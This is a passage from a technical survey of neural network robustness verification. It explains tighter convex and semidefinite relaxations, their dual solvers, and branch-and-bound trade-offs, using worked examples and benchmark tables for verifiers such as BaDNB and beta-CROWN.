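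For the first ReLU of h, the subset containing only x₂ gives y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1, and this bound is 0 at (1, −1). The same subset gives y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for the second ReLU. Adding the two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, so the new relaxation finds the exact minimum of h.

The inputs of a neuron with n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset gives one inequality. In the CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs, each neuron in the last hidden layer has 2,048 inputs, so its number of inequalities has 617 digits. A solver cannot list them all, but it can find the most violated one in a single pass over the inputs. For given x and p, input i adds wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − p)) to the right side if it belongs to I, and wᵢUᵢp otherwise. Choosing the smaller value for every input gives the smallest right side. For the first ReLU of h at x = (1, −1) and p = 1/2, these values are 3/2 and 1/2 for x₁, and −1/2 and 1/2 for x₂. The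 smaller values are 1/2 and −1/2, which add up to 0 and correspond to the subset that contains only x₂.

### Active Set and Saddle Point

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024) builds two dual solvers around this search. Lagrangian Decomposition would not work well here, because its inner problem would become a linear program with exponentially many constraints. Both solvers instead use multipliers for all the inequalities and keep only the range of each variable in the inner problem. The solution to that problem sets each variable to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

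The first solver, Active Set, keeps almost all multipliers at zero. It starts with 500 steps on the triangle relaxation. For each neuron, it then finds the inequality that the current inner solution violates most and adds its multiplier to the problem. The size of the violation is also the supergradient for that multiplier, so the solver adds the multiplier with the steepest immediate gain. In the experiments, it added two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven.

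Each added inequality requires multiplying by a masked weight matrix, in which the entries outside I are zero. In a convolutional layer the mask changes as the filter slides across the image, so De Palma and colleagues had to write their own routine. Eighty Active Set steps after the initial 500 took about as long as 850 steps on the triangle relaxation alone, which suggests that a step with masks takes roughly four times as long as one without. Each inequality also uses more memory, because its mask has as many entries as the weight matrix. On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, the second layer's mask has 49 million entries, and the graphics processor could fit only one added inequality per neuron.

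The second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this limit. The multipliers affect the Lagrangian only through a few weighted sums per neuron, so the solver stores only those sums. Each Frank–Wolfe step mixes the current sums with those at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, at most one of a neuron's exponentially many multipliers is nonzero, and the single-pass search finds it. The region has such corners only if the solver caps the total of each neuron's multipliers. If the cap is too low, it excludes the best multipliers, so the bound is looser but still valid.

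De Palma and colleagues compared both solvers with Gurobi, which added one inequality per neuron to the triangle relaxation. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Active Set produced tighter bounds than Gurobi on average after 600 steps, in about a twentieth of the time. Saddle Point also produced tighter bounds than Gurobi but needed more steps than Active Set to do so. On the network with 7,000 neurons per layer, Active Set produced looser bounds than Gurobi because it used only one inequality per neuron, while Saddle Point produced tighter bounds than either in less time.

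### When a tighter bound is not worth its price

In branch-and-bound, a tighter bound saves time only if it removes enough subproblems to offset the extra time needed to compute it. The table shows the average time in seconds, with the average number of subproblems in brackets, for 100 CIFAR-10 properties per network with a one-hour limit. The Active Set rows use the triangle relaxation for easy subproblems.

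| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation, 180 steps | 827 (68,582) | 534 (35,877) | 253 (9,347) |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 415 (10,449) | 163 (2,402) | 200 (2,710) |
| Active Set, 600 steps | 360 (4,806) | 181 (1,404) | 148 (1,062) |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 (7,485) | 286 (1,635) | 251 (1,119) |
| Gurobi, one added inequality per neuron | 949 (1,572) | 762 (514) | 800 (392) |

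A hundred steps of Active Set cut the time by about half on the base network and by more than two thirds on the wide one. Increasing the number of steps to 600 reduces the time further on two networks but increases it on the third, and 1,650 steps are slower than 600 on all three. Gurobi takes the longest and solves the fewest subproblems, partly because it ran out of time on up to 15% of the properties. The test also favours tight relaxations, because its creators left out properties that the triangle relaxation could prove without splitting.

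The verifier estimates the size of the remaining search to decide which bound to use. If each split raises the bound by i on average, a subproblem with a bound of −b needs about b/i further levels of splitting, or roughly 2^(b/i + 1) subproblems. A relaxation that is tighter by δ divides this number by 2^(δ/i). If it raises the bound as much as three splits would, it can take up to eight times as long per subproblem without increasing the total time.

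A few splits can replace a tighter relaxation. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the proximal solver for the triangle relaxation verified 401 in an average of 2.5 seconds with at most five rounds of splitting. Three methods with tighter relaxations and no splitting verified 390 to 399 in 15 to 105 seconds, though their results come from other papers, so the times are not strictly comparable. Active Set with up to ten rounds of splitting verified 434 in 7 seconds.

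### Zonotopes: a harder inner problem

Anderson's inequalities do not tighten the relaxation in the running example. Each neuron has a single input, so the only subsets of its inputs are the empty set and the full set, and the relaxation is still the triangle. The proof requires a relaxation that links the two neurons.

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) adds this kind of information without adding multipliers. It keeps the dual of Lagrangian Decomposition, with one multiplier per hidden neuron, but minimises the inner problem over a zonotope instead of the usual box, in which each ReLU input varies between its own bounds. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Ee in which every entry of e lies between −1 and 1. The columns of E, called generators, describe how the inputs of different neurons vary together.

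In the running example, both ReLU inputs equal x, so the zonotope is the diagonal of a square. With all multipliers at zero, the last layer's objective on this diagonal is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4 = 1/4, so the first evaluation of the dual proves the property.

The inner problem over a zonotope no longer splits into one small minimisation per neuron. Jordan and colleagues prove that it is as hard as verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard. They therefore divide each layer's neurons into pairs and minimise over one polygon per pair. A polygon with m generators has at most 2m corners, and the minimum lies at a corner, at a point where the polygon crosses an axis, or at the origin. The solver finds these candidates once, using on the order of m log m operations per pair, and each later step only has to compare them.

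After the ascent, the solver can merge pairs into larger groups and minimise over those with binary variables for the ReLU phases. It can stop this search early and use the lower bound found so far. An experiment on an MNIST network with 960 neurons shows where the extra work is worthwhile:

| Stage | Added time (s) | Improvement in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps with pairs | 6.0 | – |
| One evaluation with medium groups | 1.4 | 4.8 |
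| 50 further steps with binary variables | about 154 | 0.8 |
| One evaluation with larger groups | about 8 | 5.3 |

Hard inner problems were thus worth solving in a final evaluation but not during the ascent. On the CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs, Jordan and colleagues' method took 7.6 seconds per bound with pairs and 11.0 seconds when the last evaluation used groups of 20. Active Set took 10.2 seconds, and the proximal solver for the triangle relaxation took 1.5.

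On a small convolutional MNIST network, the zonotope method verified 52.6% of images in 38 seconds each, compared with 16.6% in 6 seconds for the same kind of dual using boxes instead of zonotopes. An earlier paper reported that β-CROWN, which uses looser bounds but adds splitting, verified 72.7% in 7 seconds. Jordan and colleagues did not combine their bounds with splitting, and they doubt that doing so would outperform β-CROWN.

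### A few joint inequalities

A verifier can also add linear inequalities that each involve several neurons. For the running example, y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 would be enough. Generating such inequalities for a whole network takes a long time, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) generates them for only two or three neurons at a time.

The method selects neurons using a rule adapted from one for choosing splits. For every neuron whose phase is still undecided, it fixes each phase in turn and computes linear bounds on the network's output. The neuron's score is the average width of the resulting output ranges. The method then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

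For d selected neurons, each inequality bounds a weighted sum of terms, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each term compares a neuron's output with one of its linear bounds. At least two weights must be nonzero, which leaves 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, or 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method uses both the upper and the lower linear bounds, which doubles these numbers. It computes the constant in each inequality from a dual problem, once for every combination of phases, and keeps the weakest result so that the inequality is always valid. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on all neurons.

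Shmuel and Katz made Marabou run this step before its search and tested it on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per question. The table shows how many each version solved. The standard version uses DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, and the version in the last column applies joint inequalities to nearly all neurons.

| Network | Questions | Standard | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
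|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

Selection raised the total number of solved questions from 202 to 301, but 65 of the additional 99 came from a single network. On most networks, the standard version also answered dozens of easy questions faster. Applying the inequalities to nearly all neurons usually took so long that the search could not finish. The exception was the network with bilinear and softmax layers, where this version solved every question.

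### How semidefinite relaxations relate neurons

Semidefinite relaxations cover all pairs of neurons at once. They start from the quadratic description of a ReLU, y² = yz with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and replace every product of two variables with an entry of a matrix. The matrix has one row for each variable and one for the constant 1. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, which keeps the square of any linear combination of variables non-negative even though the entries no longer have to be true products.

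In h, let s = y₁ + y₂ and d = y₁ − y₂. Adding the equations y₁² = y₁(x₁ + x₂) and y₂² = y₂(x₁ − x₂) and rearranging gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

Since the second square is non-negative, s is at most x₁ + √2, and so at most 1 + √2. The lower bound on h is therefore 3/2 − √2, or about 0.09, so h is positive. The triangle relaxation cannot reproduce this argument because it has no variables for products such as x₂y₁.

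Semidefinite programs are hard to solve for large networks because interior-point methods, the standard solvers, need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* estimates this at about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. It introduces SDP-FO, a solver that needs memory proportional to the number of activations.

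SDP-FO first rescales all N variables to [−1, 1]. For fixed multipliers the Lagrangian is then c + r·x + ½xᵀHx, where c, r and H depend linearly on the multipliers, apart from constants. With v = (1, x) and a matrix M that contains r and H, this equals c + ½vᵀMv. Let e be the smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ), for any numbers κᵢ ≥ 0. Then

L ≥ c + ½[(N + 1)·min(0, e) − Σκᵢ],

because the squared length of v is at most N + 1 and the added terms κᵢvᵢ² sum to at most Σκᵢ. The right side is the dual value that SDP-FO maximises. The only conditions on the multipliers concern their signs. If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the bound is lower but still valid, so SDP-FO does not need the diagonal-dominance shortcut of PGD-SDP.

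A supergradient requires the eigenvector for e. The Lanczos algorithm approximates it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. SDP-FO does not need to store the matrix during the ascent. But Lanczos can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the bound too high, so SDP-FO computes the final bound with an exact decomposition. This takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step. The dual also has kinks wherever several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, so the curvature of the quadratic terms does not make the ascent fast.

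On a CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 activations, SDP-FO verified 39.6% of images and linear programming verified 5.8%, while 53.0% withstood an attack. On a network with about 20,000 activations, SDP-FO verified 32.8% and linear programming 2.2%, while 64.0% withstood the attack. The difference between the share that withstood the attack and the share SDP-FO verified therefore grew from 13.4 to 31.2 percentage points. One problem could take up to three hours on a graphics processor. On small networks, SDP-FO's bounds were only slightly below those of an interior-point solver, so most of the remaining error there was relaxation gap. Better intermediate bounds removed much of that gap.

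These times apply to one wrong class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a full robustness proof needs 999 semidefinite programs per image. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) combine them into one. They add a variable βⱼ for each wrong class, which is 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and 0 for the others, and minimise s_c − Σ βⱼsⱼ, where s_c is the correct class's score. Before relaxation, the minimum equals the smallest margin over all wrong classes. The relaxed problem can divide β among several classes, which may loosen the bound, so they add inequalities that link β to the scores. They also use a smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers and remove stable neurons from these matrices.

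### One extra number per layer

*SDP-CROWN* uses a semidefinite relaxation to improve bound propagation without solving a large program. It addresses inputs within a fixed Euclidean distance of a centre, which form a ball. Bound propagation encloses this ball in a box before choosing linear bounds for the ReLUs. In n dimensions the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

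For example, bound propagation gives −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around zero the lower bound −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, which is valid on the whole square around the disc. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but raises the constant to −√2/2, because the bound only has to hold on the disc. This raises the bound's minimum over the disc from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the function's true minimum there.

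The general formula for the constant contains one new parameter λ ≥ 0 per layer, the multiplier of the ball constraint. For one layer with slope vector g and a ball of radius ρ around zero, the best λ improves the constant from −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of g's negative entries to −ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares, a factor of at most √n. The verifier optimises λ together with the slopes of α-CROWN.

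On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN verified 2.5% in 47 seconds and β-CROWN 5% in 289 seconds. An attack showed that at most 72.5% of the images were robust. Multiplying together each layer's largest stretching factor verified 47.5% in about a second, partly because the researchers had trained the networks to keep this product small. SDP-CROWN does not replace a full semidefinite relaxation. It verified 32.5% of images on a small MNIST network, compared with 53% for a full semidefinite solver that took about 0.3 hours per image.

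### The doubly non-negative relaxation

Standard semidefinite relaxations still cannot prove the running example. What they lack is the fact that products of non-negative variables are non-negative. Write each ReLU input as the difference between its positive part y and its negative part n, where both are non-negative and yn = 0. Both neurons receive x, so

y₁ − n₁ = y₂ − n₂.

Multiplying by y₁ gives y₁² = y₁y₂ − y₁n₂, which is at most y₁y₂ if y₁n₂ ≥ 0. Multiplying by y₂ gives y₂² ≤ y₁y₂ in the same way. Together they imply (y₁ − y₂)² ≤ 0, so y₁ = y₂ and f = 1/4.

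The doubly non-negative relaxation adds exactly these conditions by requiring every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. This adds on the order of n² inequalities for n variables. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This reduces the number of unknowns from about n² to 2n and ensures that the matrix is positive semidefinite.

However, the factorised problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's global minimum, and the value there is not a safe lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for multipliers that certify the solution. They form a matrix S from the objective and the multiplier-weighted constraints. If S has no negative eigenvalues and the multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions, the solution is the global minimum of the relaxation.

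For ordinary semidefinite relaxations, the multipliers are usually unique, and solving a linear system gives S. With the non-negativity conditions, they are no longer unique. At an exact solution, either the positive or the negative part of each neuron's input is zero, so the row of Y for that part is zero. All n entries in the corresponding row of YYᵀ are then at their limit of zero. How these entries respond to a small change depends only on the two numbers in that row of Y, so many combinations of multipliers can balance the same two numbers. The solver returns one of these combinations, and the resulting S may have a negative eigenvalue even if the solution is optimal.

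Zhang and colleagues search for the valid multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S. This search is a semidefinite program as large as the original, and they solve it with an interior-point method, so for now certification removes the factorisation's computational advantage. The search can stop at the first S without negative eigenvalues, and they leave a faster version to future work. A verifier needs only a positive bound, not a proof of optimality. Correcting for a negative eigenvalue, as SDP-FO does, might turn imperfect multipliers into a valid bound, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

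On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the factorised method matched the exact minimum 95% of the time. Across all the tests, the relaxation itself was exact in all but two cases, and no suboptimal solution satisfied the certificate. In a separate timing test, the interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. It remains unknown whether the relaxation is as tight on large trained networks.

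### Dual size and scale

The last table compares the size of the duals, the main work in each step, and the largest networks in the experiments described here. These network sizes are not the limits of what each method can handle, since the researchers used different hardware and had different aims.

| Relaxation and solver | Multipliers or added inequalities | Work per step | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
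| Triangle, Lagrangian Decomposition | One multiplier per hidden neuron | One forward and one backward pass | 14,000 ReLUs |
| Anderson, Active Set | Up to seven more per neuron | Masked passes, more with each inequality | 14,000 ReLUs, with one inequality per neuron |
| Anderson, Saddle Point | Exponentially many, stored as a few sums per neuron | Masked passes and one search per neuron | 14,000 ReLUs |
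| Zonotopes in pairs | One multiplier per hidden neuron | Comparison of up to about 2m candidates per pair | 6,244 ReLUs |
| Partial multi-neuron | 8 or 40 inequalities per round | Small dual problems, then linear programs | 800 neurons |
| Semidefinite, SDP-FO | About five multipliers per neuron | Many passes to find one eigenvector | About 20,000 activations |
| SDP-CROWN | One slope per unstable ReLU and one number per layer | One backward pass | About 65,000 neurons |
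| Doubly non-negative, two columns | On the order of n² inequalities | Local search, then a full semidefinite program to certify | Ten hidden neurons in the main test |

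## Branch-and-bound: tighter bounds or more subproblems

When one bound is not enough to prove a property, a verifier can tighten the bound or split the problem. A rough estimate of the running time shows how the two compete:

time ≈ N × T × s / B.

N is the number of subproblems in the search, T is the number of ascent steps on each, and B is the number of subproblems the GPU handles at once. One step on a batch of B subproblems takes time s, about as long as a forward and a backward pass through the network.

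More ascent steps raise T and lower N, so doubling T saves time only if it removes more than half of the subproblems. A tighter relaxation also lowers N, but it raises s and often lowers B because it uses more memory.

A large B helps only when enough subproblems are open. The search starts with one, and each round at most doubles that number, so a batch of 200 takes at least eight rounds to fill. A search that ends after 40 subproblems gains little from a processor with room for thousands.

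### One round of the search

BaDNB, the verifier of De Palma and colleagues, repeats the following round until it has no subproblems left or finds a counterexample:

1. Take the open subproblems with the lowest bounds. The batch size in the experiments ranged from 100 to 1,600.
2. Choose an unstable ReLU in each subproblem and create two children, one where its input z is at least zero and one where z is at most zero.
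3. Start each child from its parent's multipliers.
4. Run dual ascent on all the children at the same time.
5. Run the network on the inputs x that the inner problems produced. If f(x) ≤ 0 for one of them, report a counterexample and stop.
6. Discard every child with a positive bound and keep the others for later rounds.

α,β-CROWN works in a similar way. When it splits input ranges instead of ReLUs, it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on one graphics processor, according to Li and colleagues.

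If the property is true, the verifier must eventually find a positive bound for every branch of the tree, so the order of the subproblems hardly changes how many it has to solve. The order matters more if the verifier stops early. The lowest bound among the open subproblems is a valid bound for the whole problem, and the verifier raises that bound fastest by working on the subproblems with the lowest bounds first.

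In Lagrangian Decomposition, a child that inherits its parent's multipliers and intermediate bounds starts with a bound at least as high as its parent's. An unstable neuron with multiplier ρ contributes min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u) to the parent's bound, with one term for each corner of its triangle. Splitting on that neuron removes one term from the minimum, which leaves min(0, (ρ − c)u) for the child with z ≥ 0 and min(ρl, 0) for the child with z ≤ 0.

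However, the smaller of these two contributions equals the parent's, so the weaker child starts at the parent's bound. Only further ascent or better intermediate bounds can raise it.

### Splitting the running example

The two neurons in f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4 have inputs z₁ and z₂, both equal to x. The best bound from the triangle relaxation is −1/4. The verifier now splits the first neuron.

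In the child with z₁ ≥ 0, x lies in [0, 1] and y₁ = x. If the verifier also recomputes the range of z₂, it finds [0, 1], so the second neuron is stable too. Then y₂ = x and the bound is 1/4. In the other child both neurons output zero, and the bound is again 1/4. The search ends with three nodes, the root and its two children.

Now suppose that the verifier keeps the range [−1, 1] that it found for z₂ at the root. In the child with z₁ ≥ 0, it minimises

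x − (x + 1)/2 + 1/4 = x/2 − 1/4

over [0, 1], which gives −1/4 at x = 0. In the other child it minimises −x/2 − 1/4 over [−1, 0], with the same result. The split has gained nothing, and the verifier has to split the second neuron in both children. All four grandchildren have a bound of 1/4, so the tree has seven nodes.

Recomputing intermediate bounds does not guarantee the smaller tree. BaBSR, the earlier search method that De Palma and colleagues improved, recomputes them only for layers after the split, and here both neurons are in the same layer. The calculation must also use the constraint x ≥ 0, because z₂ still ranges from −1 to 1 over the original box.

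### Multipliers for split constraints

Plain bound propagation cannot use such constraints. It bounds each neuron independently, so a split may not tighten the result, as *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out. Bound propagation replaces the split ReLU with the correct linear function but still minimises over the whole input box. In the child with z₁ ≥ 0, it minimises x/2 − 1/4 over [−1, 1] and gets −3/4. This minimum is at x = −1, which the subproblem excludes.

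Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with one multiplier β ≥ 0 per split. When the backward pass reaches a split neuron, it adds −βz if the subproblem requires z ≥ 0, and +βz if it requires z ≤ 0. Inside the subproblem the added term is never positive, so every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound. In the child with z₁ ≥ 0, the objective becomes (1/2 − β)x − 1/4, and its minimum over the box is

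−1/4 − |β − 1/2|.

Setting β = 1/2 gives a bound of −1/4, the best possible with the old range for z₂. The bound drops to −3/4 when β = 0, as in plain bound propagation.

This is the root's dual function g(a) with a = 1 − β. At the root, the slope a of the lower line must lie between 0 and 1. In this child, the line ax must stay below the ReLU only for x ≥ 0, so any slope up to 1 is valid, including the negative slopes that the multiplier β makes available.

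The table shows all seven nodes when the range of z₂ stays at [−1, 1].

| Subproblem | Inputs it contains | Bound with the best β | Bound with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1/4 | −3/4 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −1/4 | −3/4 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x = 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | x = 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
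| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With β = 0, both children have worse bounds than the root. The verifier can keep the root's bound of −1/4 for them, because a parent's bound is also valid for its children. The two leaves that contain only x = 0 are a more serious problem. In the leaf with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, bound propagation minimises x + 1/4 over the whole box and gets −3/4. Both neurons have a fixed phase, so the verifier cannot split further and never proves the property. Setting the multiplier for z₁ ≥ 0 to 1 cancels the terms in x and gives a bound of 1/4.

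The multipliers also let the verifier discard subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose two splits require x − 1/2 ≥ 0 and −x − 1/2 ≥ 0, which contradict each other. If both have the same multiplier β, the added terms are β(1/2 − x) + β(x + 1/2) = β. The bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier discards the subproblem once the bound is positive. Wang and colleagues use this property in their proof that β-CROWN with branch-and-bound is complete. Without split multipliers, a verifier needs a slower check, such as a linear program, to detect these cases.

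For a box of half-width ε around x₀, the bound has the form

g(β) = −ε‖w + Pβ‖₁ + (Pᵀx₀ + q)·β + w·x₀ + r,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The vector w and the number r describe the linear bound without split constraints, and P and q describe how the multipliers change it. Wang and colleagues maximise this by supergradient ascent, resetting negative multipliers to zero. The absolute values give g kinks and flat-sided pieces but no curvature, so split constraints do not make the dual strongly concave. In the example, the maximum is exactly at the kink.

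Wang and colleagues prove that with fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and split multipliers together reach the optimum of the linear program with split constraints. β-CROWN can exceed this optimum if it also improves the intermediate bounds. In the example, a multiplier of 1 for x ≥ 0 raises the lower bound on z₂ from −1 to 0, which leads to the three-node tree.

### Exact, approximate and one-pass bounds

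To test how tight the bounds in a branch-and-bound search should be, De Palma and colleagues ran BaBSR with several bounding methods on the 100 CIFAR-10 properties per network that they had used to compare dual solvers. Gurobi solved each triangle relaxation exactly. The proximal solver ran 100 steps, starting from the parent subproblem's multipliers. Bound propagation used the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, without split multipliers.

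Each entry in the table gives the average time in seconds, with the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts in brackets. A timeout counts as one hour.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,352 (7,014; 25%) | 1,237 (2,737; 17%) | 783 (848; 7%) |
| Proximal solver | 809 (166,478; 20%) | 499 (80,704; 10%) | 207 (18,140; 3%) |
| Bound propagation | 2,418 (725,628; 66%) | 3,043 (736,415; 84%) | 2,055 (382,353; 53%) |

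The proximal solver, with bounds of intermediate tightness, was the fastest on all three networks. On the wide network, it processed about 30 times as many subproblems as Gurobi in 40% of the time. Bound propagation processed nine times as many subproblems as the proximal solver but still failed on most properties.

Gurobi's result is partly due to hardware. Gurobi ran on six CPU cores, while the other methods ran on a GPU and bounded 200 or 300 subproblems at once. On the wide network, Gurobi took about 450 milliseconds per subproblem and the proximal solver took about 6, but the test does not show how much of this difference comes from the algorithm. The subproblem counts include searches that ran out of time, so they understate how many subproblems a complete proof would need.

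Bound propagation probably fails for two reasons. De Palma and colleagues point out that it cannot pass dual information from parent to child, so it computes every bound from scratch. It also ignores the split constraints, so it cannot prove some leaves in the running example. On the wide network, timeouts account for about 3,024 seconds of its 3,043-second average, so the average mostly reflects how often it timed out.

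Bound propagation saved less time per subproblem than one might expect. It took about 4 milliseconds on the wide network, only a third less than the proximal solver with its 100 steps. This suggests that most of the time went into work that both methods share. BaBSR recomputes intermediate bounds after every split, which can mean thousands of bounds per subproblem. With F for the time this shared work takes per batch, a better estimate is

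time ≈ N × (F + T × s) / B.

When F is large, extra ascent steps add relatively little to the total, so stopping them early saves little.

### How BaDNB spends its time

BaDNB reduces F by computing intermediate bounds only at the root. It keeps these bounds for the whole search, except that it fixes the signs of the neurons it splits. In the running example, this leads to seven nodes instead of three.

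BaDNB also changes the number of ascent steps during the search. The first splits usually raise the bound a lot and later ones less, so at some depth more ascent steps become a better use of time than more splits. The verifier keeps a moving average i of how much the bound rises from parent to child. It also runs each available number of steps on one test subproblem, the first it meets at depth four. It moves from its current setting to the next larger one when

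i < (rise in the test bound) × (current time per bound) / (new time per bound),

where i is the average for the subproblem with the lowest bound in the batch. For example, suppose that doubling the steps doubles the time and raises the test bound by 0.04. The verifier then switches once a split raises the bound by less than 0.02 on average.

BaDNB's rule is cautious. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* estimates that tightening a bound by δ divides the number of remaining subproblems by 2^(δ/i). By this estimate, doubling the time per subproblem would reduce total time when δ > i, but BaDNB requires δ > 2i. For a fourfold increase in time per subproblem, the thresholds are 2i and 4i respectively.

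The next table shows the effect of both choices. All three versions use the proximal solver and BaDNB's rule for choosing splits. The entries are average times in seconds, with the number of subproblems in brackets.

| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate bounds recomputed after each split | 385 (56,824) | 248 (15,750) | 18.0 (490) |
| Intermediate bounds from the root only | 329 (97,219) | 230 (43,953) | 11.4 (534) |
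| Root only, with adaptive steps (BaDNB) | 309 (38,497) | 166 (11,259) | 10.5 (368) |

On the wide network, root-only bounds nearly tripled the number of subproblems, but the time per subproblem fell from about 16 to 5 milliseconds, so the total time fell by 7%. On the deep network, the number of subproblems rose by only 9% and the time fell by over a third. Adaptive steps then cut the number of subproblems on the wide network to a quarter but nearly tripled the time per subproblem, so the total time fell by 28%.

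The best balance therefore depends on which step takes the most time. Loosening the intermediate bounds saved time because they had been slow to recompute, and tightening the final bounds did so because splitting had become unproductive. Better splits had a larger effect than either change, and had already reduced the average time on the wide network from 524 to 247 seconds.

De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, where it had to rule out all nine wrong classes. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs and input changes of up to 2/255, BaDNB took 211 seconds on average and timed out on 5% of properties, while BaBSR with the same proximal solver took 842 seconds and timed out on 22%. On the network with 49,411 ReLUs and input changes of up to 8/255, BaDNB took 667 seconds and timed out on 14%, while BaBSR took 1,249 seconds and timed out on 34%.

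### Results of β-CROWN

β-CROWN makes a different trade. It bounds each subproblem with a few steps of gradient ascent and relies on the graphics processor to work through very many of them. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same three networks and properties, with the same rule for choosing splits as BaDNB. The table also includes the earlier verifier from *Fast and Complete*, which optimises slopes but has no split multipliers.

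| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 (119,523; 17%) | 496 (80,520; 9%) | 106 (2,455; 1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 (38,239; 7%) | 166 (11,214; 4%) | 10.5 (368; 0%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 (208,018; 3%) | 78 (116,913; 2%) | 5.7 (41; 0%) |

On the wide network, β-CROWN processed ten times as many subproblems as BaDNB in less than half the time. It took about 0.7 milliseconds per subproblem, while BaDNB took 15. On the deep network, β-CROWN needed a ninth as many subproblems as BaDNB, so fast bounds do not always mean a larger tree. The results for the other verifiers come from their own papers, so hardware may account for some of the difference. β-CROWN solved over 90% of the properties on each network within ten seconds, and a few difficult ones account for most of its average time.

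These results differ from De Palma and colleagues' test, in which bound propagation came last, because β-CROWN includes the split constraints and optimises its bounds. A verifier can therefore use fairly rough bounds as long as they improve after a split.

Wang and colleagues also stopped the search early and compared the result with methods that use tighter relaxations without splitting. PRIMA generates inequalities that each involve several neurons, and SDP-FO solves a semidefinite relaxation. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each method verified and the average time per image. Perturbations are at most 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column gives an upper limit on the percentage verified, obtained from an attack.

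| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 1.0 (0.1 s) | 44.5 (136 s) | 43.4 (over 20 h) | 70.5 (21 s) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 activations | 23.5 (0.4 s) | 37.5 (34 s) | 39.6 (over 25 h) | 41.5 (50 s) | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 activations | 21.5 (0.5 s) | 38.0 (344 s) | 32.8 (over 25 h) | 46.5 (32 s) | 65.0 |

Splitting a loose relaxation verified more images than either tighter relaxation did without splits, by more than 25 percentage points on the MNIST network. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, however, even many quickly solved subproblems left 18.5% of the images undecided.

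The result depends on the input set. These perturbations form a box, which suits bound propagation, but for inputs within a Euclidean ball, SDP-CROWN did far better than β-CROWN.

### Paying for tighter nodes

MN-BaB, a verifier that Claudio Ferrari, Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2022, combines the two approaches. It adds inequalities like PRIMA's to the relaxation of each subproblem, gives each inequality a multiplier, and optimises these multipliers together with the slopes and split multipliers on a graphics processor. It spends more time on each subproblem than β-CROWN but is designed to need fewer of them.

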